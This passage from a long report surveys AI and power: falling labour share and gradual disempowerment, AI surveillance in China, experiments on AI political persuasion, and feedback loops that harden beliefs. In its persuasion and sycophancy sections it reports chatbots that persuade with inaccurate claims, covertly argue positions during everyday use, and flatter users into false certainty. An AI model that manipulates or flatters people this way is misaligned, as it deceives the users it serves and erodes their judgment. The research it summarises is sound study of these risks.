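| Drago and Laine | Powerful actors no longer profit from ordinary people | Owners of AI and governments, at least at first | A rich economy that neglects most people |
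| Kasirzadeh | Many harms that make each other worse | Perhaps nobody | Collapse after a shock |
| Lepore | Companies take over public communication | A few billionaires | Corporate rule that people can still end |

These differences affect what would count as evidence and which remedies would help. A stable and prosperous automated economy would count against Kasirzadeh's account, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could hide a loss of human influence. Breaking up the largest AI companies would directly address Lepore's concern, but it would do little about the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and might increase it.

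### Work, income and public decisions so far

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers outside farming received a smaller share of business output as compensation than at any time since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts this labour share at 52.7 per cent. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives a figure of 66.2 per cent for the end of 1960.

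A broader measure shows the same trend. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 will likely be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of all US income.

These figures weaken Kulveit and colleagues' claim that labour's share of US output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, although that claim rests on a different measure. But AI can't have caused most of the decline. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, says the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. That was two decades before companies used AI widely. At the average pace since 2001, labour's share would take more than a century to reach zero. The argument for gradual disempowerment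 depends on a much faster fall, which its proponents expect only once AI can do most jobs.

Employment figures show no collapse either. In the third quarter of 2026, business output outside farming grew at a yearly rate of 4.9 per cent while hours worked did not increase. Early automation might look like this, but it is only one quarter. Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, barely above the 2.2 per cent average since 1947.

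In his February speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr 2026), Barr said that the American labour market was stabilising after a slowdown the previous summer. HR Grapevine's *'Jobless boom'* (2026) reports that he also described three possible futures. In one, productivity soars while many people become "essentially unemployable". He thought companies seemed to be adopting AI gradually at the time.

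Few people own enough capital to live on if their wages disappear. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households owned about 87 per cent of household-owned shares in 2025, while the poorer half owned about 1 per cent.

The number of public decisions AI makes is harder to measure. US federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, over twice as many as a year earlier, but the count includes many tools that aren't used to make decisions. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security forces, as well as the share of major company decisions that AI makes.

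An older case shows that governments can take such decisions back. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple automated formula to calculate welfare debts, and it wrongly demanded about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. Legal challenges and public anger ended it within about five years, and the government repaid the money it had collected. Courts could overrule the government, and the victims' lawyers could understand the formula. The victims would have found it harder to challenge a system that nobody could explain.

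### Would full automation make inequality grow without limit?

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate when the return on capital is higher than the rate of economic growth. Some economists objected that the return falls as capital accumulates, because each additional machine is worth less without more workers to run it. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation would remove this limit, since robots could run the machines. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing unless governments tax capital heavily.

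If nobody earns wages, the ratio between two fortunes after *t* years is

$$\frac{W_1(t)}{W_2(t)}=\frac{W_1(0)}{W_2(0)}\left(\frac{1+g_1}{1+g_2}\right)^{t}$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the yearly growth rates of the fortunes after their owners' spending. If the rates are equal, the ratio never changes, so automation alone would freeze inequality without increasing it. But richer people usually reinvest more of their income and often earn higher returns. Suppose one fortune is 100 times the size of another and grows by 8 per cent a year, while the smaller one grows by 2 per cent. After 50 years it is about 1,700 times as large, and the ratio keeps rising.

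A modest wealth tax can stop inequality from growing without limit. Suppose the richest 1 per cent of people own the fast-growing fortunes and everyone else owns the slow-growing ones. If the government takes 1 per cent of all wealth each year and divides it equally among everyone, the ratio between a fast-growing fortune and a slow-growing one levels off at about 500. With a 5 per cent tax, it falls to about 26. Inequality grows without limit only if poorer people have no income that rises with the economy. Wages provide that income now, and a public dividend could replace them.

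Inequality could also stop growing because rich people divide their estates among several heirs, give their money away or invest badly. Shortages of land and energy might reduce returns. The harder problem is political, because the tax would fall on people who could afford heavy lobbying and could threaten to move their capital abroad.

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine argues that AI will make factories and data centres matter more than people, so society will have less reason to care about people and existing powers will become more entrenched. This worries him more than inequality between people. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, doubts that owning capital will be enough to keep power. England's landed aristocracy was rich when the Industrial Revolution began, yet it lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. If Millidge is right, today's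 owners may not keep their power, but that would do little to help people who own nothing.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group leave out most of what people would do about these changes. In both accounts, he objects, every feedback loop makes the danger worse and none slows it down. Technology advances under its own momentum while society looks on. He identifies several missing processes:

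- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about AI, whatever its measured effects. A sound bank can fail if its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. In the same way, workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if their employer had other reasons.
- **Mobilisation and conflict.** English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to restrict the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. People whose living depends on AI could form a rival movement to defend it.
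- **Differences between countries.** The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party can control both AI companies and public debate. Disempowerment may therefore take different paths, or happen in only some places. Early choices, such as whether developers release their models' weights, could also send countries in different directions.
- **Attachment and resentment.** Some people will grow fond of AI companions and defend them. Others will resist systems that seem to limit their freedom.

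Society could change suddenly because people expect very powerful AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". Fear of losing control could lead people to stop or redirect AI development, in which case predicting disempowerment would help to prevent it.

He doesn't claim to predict what will happen. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that society might follow the gradual path for years before unrest broke out. He also warns that humanity's escape from earlier technological dangers doesn't guarantee that it will escape this one.

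The critique identifies a real gap but overstates how one-sided Kulveit and colleagues are. They discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance, and argue that competition will weaken these constraints. The machine-breakers are also a mixed example, because the British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made breaking textile machinery punishable by death, and the machines spread anyway.

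The timing of resistance may matter more than whether it occurs. Suppose people's influence is scored from 0 to 100. Automation removes 2 points a year, while resistance restores 3 points a year at a score of 100 and proportionally less at lower scores. At 80, resistance restores 2.4 points, so people regain influence. At 50, it restores only 1.5, so they keep losing it. The two effects balance at about 67. The numbers are invented, but they show how Jedlička could be right about the early stages and Kulveit and colleagues about the later ones.

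Models that leave out resistance can't show whether a gradual loss of human influence would become irreversible. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a society where people keep their votes but lose real power. In the simulation, common safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. However, Sahoo connects the causes only through loops that reinforce the decline, so much of this result is built into the model's assumptions.

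#### Resistance to data centres

American opposition to data centres provides a small test. According to Harvard FAS, Lepore's book ends with a "growing and increasingly noisy tech backlash" and refers to proposals such as New York's data centre moratorium law. In the podcast interview reported by Tech Times UK, she said people want neither AI nor data centres.

Proposals like New York's support Jedlička's claim that people will not just watch. They also suggest that people have some influence that doesn't depend on their jobs, because AI needs buildings, electricity and water, which local voters can sometimes refuse to provide. That influence could last after employers stopped needing workers, as long as governments still respected people's votes.

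But people can oppose a data centre just because they dislike the noise or fear higher electricity bills, so their opposition is weak evidence that they would act to protect their political influence. A company that one town rejects can also build in another, which gains the tax revenue. This is a small-scale version of the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A state law is harder to avoid, but a company could still move to another state or country. The backlash would be stronger evidence against gradual disempowerment if it led to national or international limits or made AI companies change their plans.

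### Votes, ownership and honest advice

Voters keep their legal rights when they lose their jobs, so a majority without work could elect a government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income. Drago and Laine themselves cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that already had fairly strong democracies did not. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that votes have less influence when officials depend on AI for advice, and that governments lose less by restricting the rights of people they don't need.

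That reply is incomplete, because someone would have to decide to restrict those rights, and voters could remove that person at the next election. For democracy to fail, either a leader has to deliberately entrench their power, or voters have to stop noticing that their choices make no difference. The second is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, and it is harder to detect.

People could also own the AI. Norway's public investment fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen, and a similar fund could own shares in AI companies. This would give people an income and some control over the companies. But they would still need courts and police to enforce their ownership, and the managers of large funds usually cast shareholder votes on behalf of the people whose money they invest.

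Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. If everyone had a delegate as capable as those of large companies, people could keep their influence without negotiating themselves. But if better delegates cost more to run, those who had already lost their income would have the weakest ones.

A final objection is that properly aligned AI would warn people. An assistant that cared about its user's long-term interests could point out that a law or business decision was taking away people's influence, and suggest alternatives. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each system with its own user isn't enough. A company's AI would pursue the company's goals. Even if the company knew the danger, it might still automate because its competitors would.

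A warning is useful only if people can agree on a response. Governments have known for decades that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, but they have struggled to cooperate because each gains by leaving the sacrifices to others. AI could make cooperation easier by forecasting a policy's consequences, finding acceptable compromises and checking that everyone keeps their promises. Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on such tools. These tools would help most while voters and workers can still pressure the companies and governments that would have to agree.

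## Surveillance, persuasion and the durability of authoritarian rule

Voters and workers have much less power to resist under an authoritarian government, but keeping control is still difficult. The ruler has to watch a large population, trust the people who do the watching, and get honest information from subordinates who are afraid to give it. If AI makes these tasks easier, authoritarian rule could last longer.

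### What control costs

Page (2026) recounts in *AI and democracy* that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near the end of the regime. The population was about 16 million, so one person in 57 worked for the Stasi or informed for it. China would need about 25 million people to match that ratio. Page, like Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, suggests that AI could do this surveillance instead.

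Surveillance alone doesn't keep a regime in power, however. East Germany's Stasi knew about the discontent of 1989, but the security forces held back when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig that October, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

The officials who carry out surveillance can also undermine it by taking bribes, warning their friends, leaking documents and delaying orders they dislike. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that such officials have quietly protected democracy and that autocrats could use AI to root them out. A state has far fewer officials than citizens, so watching officials closely would cost much less than watching everyone. But the ruler would have to trust whoever ran that system, and that person would know every senior official's secrets.

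Fear also distorts what rulers hear. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports while tens of millions of people starved. AI could check such claims against satellite images of the fields. It would be less useful for finding out what people think, because people who know they are being watched hide their opinions. A model trained on their messages would reflect what they dare to write, and stricter surveillance would make this bias worse.

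### How AI could create problems for a ruler

Software that predicts who is dangerous will make mistakes, and the ruler has to choose which kind to accept. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". The table shows what happens with three versions of the software in a hypothetical country with 100 million adults, 10,000 of whom are organising against the government.

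| Version | Organisers found | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: finds 90% of organisers, flags 1% of everyone else | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Cautious: finds 50%, flags 0.01% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| More accurate: finds 90%, flags 0.01% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

With the sensitive version, more than 99 per cent of the people the police investigate are innocent, and harassing them may create new opponents. The cautious version misses half of the organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better engineering can't remove this dilemma, because real threats are rare and people change their behaviour to avoid detection. They are right, but the last row shows that better engineering can make it much less severe. Some rulers also don't mind punishing the innocent. In 1937, for example, Stalin's government gave its regional police arrest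 quotas.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's "zero covid" policy. Local officials, whose superiors judged them on stability, enforced harsh lockdowns for almost three years. Protests spread across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the restrictions. The case shows how badly a government can misjudge public anger despite extensive surveillance. But bad incentives and a rigid policy caused much of the trouble, regardless of the software's role. The Communist Party also stayed in power by changing the policy.

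A government that buys its surveillance system depends on the seller for repairs and updates. A foreign seller might copy the data, or its government might order it to stop supplying the system, much as the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Large states can avoid this by building their own systems, and smaller ones can download open-weight models, which nobody can take back.

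Chatbots also create a problem for authoritarian governments that face-recognition systems do not, because they can discuss politics and may not keep to the official line. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed two chatbots from its messaging service after they gave unpatriotic answers. One had answered that it did not love the Communist Party. China now requires human review of politically sensitive functions in generative AI. This review would have to continue for as long as companies kept updating their models, since later training can weaken a model's rules.

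### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese officials buy AI to control unrest and whether it works. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these events by place and date with government purchases, including 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

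To see whether unrest leads to purchases of facial-recognition AI, they compared each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the police purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest attributable to the weather. Rain may keep protesters at home, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. The researchers used a statistical procedure to pick, from 18 weather measures, the combinations that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when unrest also occurred elsewhere in China. A one-standard-deviation rise in this weather-driven unrest increased purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

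They used the weather again to test whether the technology reduces unrest. If *A* is the number of standard deviations by which a prefecture's past purchases of police AI exceed the average, their basic estimate is

$$\text{effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest} \approx 0.92 - 0.23A$$

The effect was 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of AI (*A* = 0) and 0.69 in one with one standard deviation more, a reduction of a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

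Although the weather is random, the AI purchases were not, so prefectures with more AI might have been better at preventing unrest for other reasons. Beraja and colleagues checked this by looking at AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, and found no significant reduction in unrest. This makes it less likely that well-run local government explains the result. The size of the effect is still uncertain, as the 95 per cent range for the basic estimate runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

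The result also may not apply to the protests that most threaten a government. People who stay at home because of rain are probably less determined than those who would risk prison, and the data end two years before the protests against China's zero-Covid policy. Beraja and colleagues say that AI is not the main source of China's political stability.

They also found that repression helped the industry. Within two years of winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had released about 10 more software products, an increase of 49 per cent. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest thus leads the government to buy technology, and the purchases pay for better technology that it can use against later unrest.

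### Exports and digital repression

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), the same researchers, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, report that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than any other country. They find that autocracies and weak democracies are most likely to import it, especially after unrest at home. An earlier version of the paper found no such pattern for AI from the United States or for other advanced technology from China, so the buyers seem to want surveillance in particular, not just Chinese goods. According to a Brookings Institution summary of the same title, autocracies and weak democracies without AI investment of their own are especially likely to buy from China. These governments would also find it hardest to replace their supplier.

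Political institutions in the buying countries tend to get worse around the time of the purchases. This doesn't show that the technology is responsible, since a government that plans to weaken its courts may also want more surveillance.

Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the average score on a measure of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They say AI is undoubtedly a big factor, partly because falling prices have made it affordable for poorer states. But the measure also covers censorship and internet shutdowns, which don't require AI, and the averages don't show how much of the rise is due to AI rather than a general decline in democracy. Scores also rose in some democracies, including the United States and Italy. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* also finds that both democracies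 and autocracies use technology in ways that erode human rights.

In *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, Dergacheva (2026) sees the ability to suppress any protest as the main danger. Beraja and colleagues measured a far smaller effect in China.

### How well AI persuades people

A ruler who could persuade people to support the government would have less need to watch them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by AI, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models and the conversations covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Across the versions tested, the models moved opinions by about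 9.4 points compared with a control group.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Training a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most convincing raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly as high as one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Personal information about the participant added less than 1 point. Governments and their opponents can therefore both persuade people without the largest models or a file on every citizen.

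The most persuasive models were often less accurate. When a later version of GPT-4o concentrated on giving information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people, though, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more convincing.

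AI was also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and professional fundraisers in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 more than the fundraisers. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

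These effects fade. In the 2025 British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that about a third of the effect on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland remained after more than a month. The team that had tested the debaters contacted its participants again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

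### Why changing opinions is not the same as control

People who change their minds don't necessarily act differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. The models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the increase came mainly from people who already supported the cause. AI may therefore be more useful for mobilising a government's existing supporters or opponents than for getting people to switch sides.

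Participants in all these experiments were also paid to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

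The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would mean a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

One reason is that 40 per cent of the first group never saw basic income mentioned. Being in that group raised the chance of receiving the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the argument's effect on the people it reached was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less convincing than a sustained argument. Participants also noticed the bias and became less willing to keep using the chatbot.

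Velez and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. Their reasoning applies less well to a dictatorship. A company that pushes its opinions may lose users to a competitor, but a state can ban the competitors and require schoolchildren to discuss politics with its own chatbot every week. Nobody knows what years of this would do. People might come to believe the chatbot, or they might only learn to give the expected answers. The Soviet Union controlled schools, newspapers and broadcasting for decades, and its government still lost public support.

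A regime can also survive even if people don't believe what it tells them. Many people who oppose a government won't protest if they expect everyone else to stay at home, just as soldiers tend to join whichever side they expect to win a coup. A government may therefore be able to survive by hiding how many people oppose it. AI could help by deleting criticism and filling social media with fake supporters. Experiments that measure people's opinions about a policy or a candidate provide little evidence of how well this would work.

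### How AI could help citizens

The same technology could help citizens check what their rulers say and do. Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones. People who used an ordinary internet search improved about as much. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

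In 2016, Brazilian activists built software called Rosie that searches politicians' expense claims for suspicious payments and publishes the results. AI could also give small opposition groups cheap versions of the legal advice, translation and research that richer organisations buy from professionals. The researchers who compared AI with debaters suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals. They also warn that AI companies could gain power by deciding which positions people can use their models to argue for.

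Feldstein and Joshi give examples of technology weakening powerful leaders. In Hungary, the exposure of corruption and new ways of reaching voters outside state-controlled media helped defeat a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young people used smartphones and social media to organise protests that forced their leaders from office. These cases show that low-cost communication can still threaten a government, but they are not evidence about AI, because the technology involved was mainly phones and social media.

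Such tools help most where citizens can act on what they learn. Evidence of a false expense claim matters if a newspaper can print it and voters can remove the politician. In China, providers of generative AI have to verify users' identities, so someone who asks a chatbot how to organise a strike may be revealing the plan to the authorities. Running an open-weight model on a private computer would avoid this risk, but the organisers would still have to contact other people, and the police need to find only a few of them to disrupt the plan.

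### Longer rule and permanent rule

Svolik's figures on how authoritarian leaders lost power by force allow a rough estimate of how much longer better surveillance could keep a ruler in power. Popular uprisings and public pressure for democracy removed about 20 per cent of these leaders. If AI reduced these two dangers by a quarter, the effect that Beraja and colleagues found for weather-driven unrest, a ruler who could expect 12 years before being overthrown would gain about eight months. If AI also halved the risk of coups by exposing disloyal officers, the expected time would rise to almost 20 years.

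These figures are only illustrative. Protests sometimes encourage officers to launch a coup, so preventing protests could help a ruler more than the calculation suggests. But surveillance that works against small protests may fail against a mass uprising. Still, the evidence makes it plausible that AI will help some authoritarian governments last years or even decades longer, mainly if they can use it to control their own officials and soldiers.

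A ruler who can now expect 12 years in power would have to cut the yearly risk of overthrow by more than 99 per cent to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. Even if AI stopped every coup, uprising and campaign for democracy, assassination and foreign intervention would limit a ruler's expected time in power to about a century. Surveillance could make assassination harder too, but it would not solve the problem of succession or prevent a stronger country from invading.

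## Whether AI use narrows and hardens beliefs

Beliefs could become more uniform and harder to change even if no ruler wanted this. Language models learn from what people write, and people now learn a great deal from language models. If people treat a model's output as independent evidence, and training treats people's writing the same way, a society could become certain of something only because its own opinions are repeated back to it.

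In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop will eventually lead a population to share false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. They predict three changes: people's beliefs become more alike, people become more confident in them, and new evidence loses its effect. Each could happen without the others, and most studies so far measure only how alike people's words or ideas are.

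### How repetition can pass for evidence

Suppose Ana and Ben each think the odds that a local factory will close are even, and then each hears a different piece of evidence that doubles those odds. Each is now 67 per cent confident that it will close. The two pieces together would justify odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

Ana and Ben both tell a chatbot their evidence, which it correctly combines to report odds of 4 to 1. Ana assumes the chatbot has sources of its own, so she multiplies its odds by her own 2 to 1 and gets 8 to 1. Ben does the same. The chatbot then combines their new opinions as if they were independent, which gives 64 to 1. Ana and Ben combine each new report with their original evidence.

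| Stage | Odds each person gives | Confidence | Odds in the chatbot's next report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own evidence only | 2 to 1 | 67% | 4 to 1 |
| After the first report | 8 to 1 | 89% | 64 to 1 |
| After the second report | 128 to 1 | 99.2% | 16,384 to 1 |
| After the third report | 32,768 to 1 | 99.997% | About 1 billion to 1 |

Nobody has learned anything new since the first report. Given the real evidence, there is still a one in five chance that the factory will stay open, but Ana and Ben are almost certain it will close. Two equally strong pieces of contrary evidence should bring Ana back to even odds, but she would now need 15.

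The loop does no harm if both sides discount what they hear. If the chatbot and the two people each gave the other side's opinion half weight, by taking the square root of the odds, everyone's odds would settle at 4 to 1, which happens to be the right answer here.

### A threshold for false certainty

Qiu and colleagues extend this idea to a group of *N* agents, made up of one AI and *N* − 1 people. All of them are trying to estimate an unknown number *μ*, and each takes a new measurement, with some random error, in every round. Let $p_t$ be the confidence that an agent's own measurements justify by round *t*, $h_t$ a person's total confidence, and $a_t$ the AI's. Then

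$$h_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2 a_t, \qquad a_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\lambda_1 h_t$$

Here $\lambda_2$ is the weight people give to the AI's stated confidence, where 1 means they take it at face value, and $\lambda_1$ is the weight the AI gives to each person. Confidence means precision, the reciprocal of the variance. Every agent averages the estimates it has, weighting each by its precision.

An opinion takes two rounds to pass from the people to the AI and back, which multiplies its weight by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate approaches *μ* if this product is 1 or less, and is certain to settle on some other value if it is above 1.

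Above the threshold, confidence from repetition grows exponentially, while real evidence grows only at a steady rate. The earliest measurements have gone through the loop the most times, so their errors count most. At a product of 1.1, a measurement from round 101 has less than a hundredth of the weight of one from round 1.

A group of 100 people would cross the threshold if the AI and its users gave each other's opinions weights above 0.1. That looks easy, but it assumes that the AI keeps adding up its users' opinions as if each were fresh evidence. If the AI gave each user a weight of 0.01, the group would cross the threshold only if people weighted the AI's claims at more than face value. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows.

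The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. At a product of 1.1, the group's final estimate is about as accurate as an average of 42 rounds of measurement, which could be very close to the truth. At a product of 2, it is only as accurate as an average of five or six rounds. In both cases the group's certainty keeps growing long after its accuracy has stopped improving, so it would never correct an early mistake.

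Nobody has measured these weights for a whole society, but *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives some idea of how much people defer to AI on a simple task. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. Over 300 trials, they changed their answer 32.7 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3 per cent of the time when it agreed. People would probably defer less on questions they care about.

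### Simulated debates and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy played a person with an opinion from a Reddit debating forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round the copies consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had seen the group's opinions. On each of the four topics, the copies' opinions ended up close together, near either 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

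The set-up made this outcome more likely. The instructions described the authority as an expert and required an unambiguous stance, and no new evidence arrived. The simulated people were also copies of one model, so they shared any leanings it had.

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations that 167,062 people had over a year. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree of groups and subgroups. Their main measure of diversity is

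$$D = 1 - \frac{\log E\left[T/T_{uv}\right]}{\log T}$$

where *T* is the number of concepts in the tree, $T_{uv}$ is the size of the smallest group containing two randomly chosen concepts, and *E* means the average. In a tree of a million concepts, *D* is 1 if random pairs have nothing in common and 0.5 if each pair shares a group of 1,000.

The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues then looked at the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which developers may have trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each time. But for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, four of the six measures showed no statistically significant change, and one of those four pointed upwards.

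Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Light users tended to raise a wider range of concepts the more they used the chatbot, perhaps because they were discovering new uses for it.

This study has no comparison group of people who didn't use a chatbot, and a new version of the chatbot may change what people use it for. The study also measures which subjects people bring up, not what they believe about them or how sure they are. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage.

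### Confidence without knowledge

Experiments show more directly that a chatbot can make people more confident without making them better informed. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". A chatbot then offered more examples over three rounds. The task typically took about five minutes.

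Of the people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9 per cent found the rule, and on average their confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. In a comparison group that saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Someone who believes the numbers increase by 2 learns nothing from 8-10-12, but may feel that it confirms the guess.

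*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated perfectly rational users talking to an agreeable chatbot for 100 rounds. When the chatbot always chose the claim that best supported the user's latest opinion, half of the users became at least 99 per cent sure of something false. Restricting the chatbot to true claims reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be flattering them also helped only partly.

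Some of these simulated users became certain of the truth and others of the opposite. Agreeable chatbots could therefore harden people's beliefs while dividing society, which is a different danger from the convergence Qiu and colleagues predict.

### Are people's words, ideas and opinions becoming more alike?

The clearest change so far is in vocabulary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes research on about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks from before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. After the release, speakers suddenly began using words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often than researchers estimated they would have without ChatGPT.

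People can share a vocabulary and still disagree. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made their style more uniform without changing their core content.

Ideas may be converging too. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks with ChatGPT or alone for seven days, and followed up a month later. The ChatGPT group lost its advantage in creativity once it lost access, but its ideas remained more alike. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who received thinking strategies from a language model produced less varied ideas, both with this help and later in the experiment without it.

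#### Opinions in writing

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 Americans each write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They picked 55 at random who could use a chatbot. The 27 who relied on it heavily took a neutral position 68.9 per cent more often than the 45 without access, while the lighter users wrote much like those 45. But people chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no strong opinion may have relied on it most.

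The same researchers asked three models to revise 86 student essays from 2021 and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small changes that went in many directions. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar.

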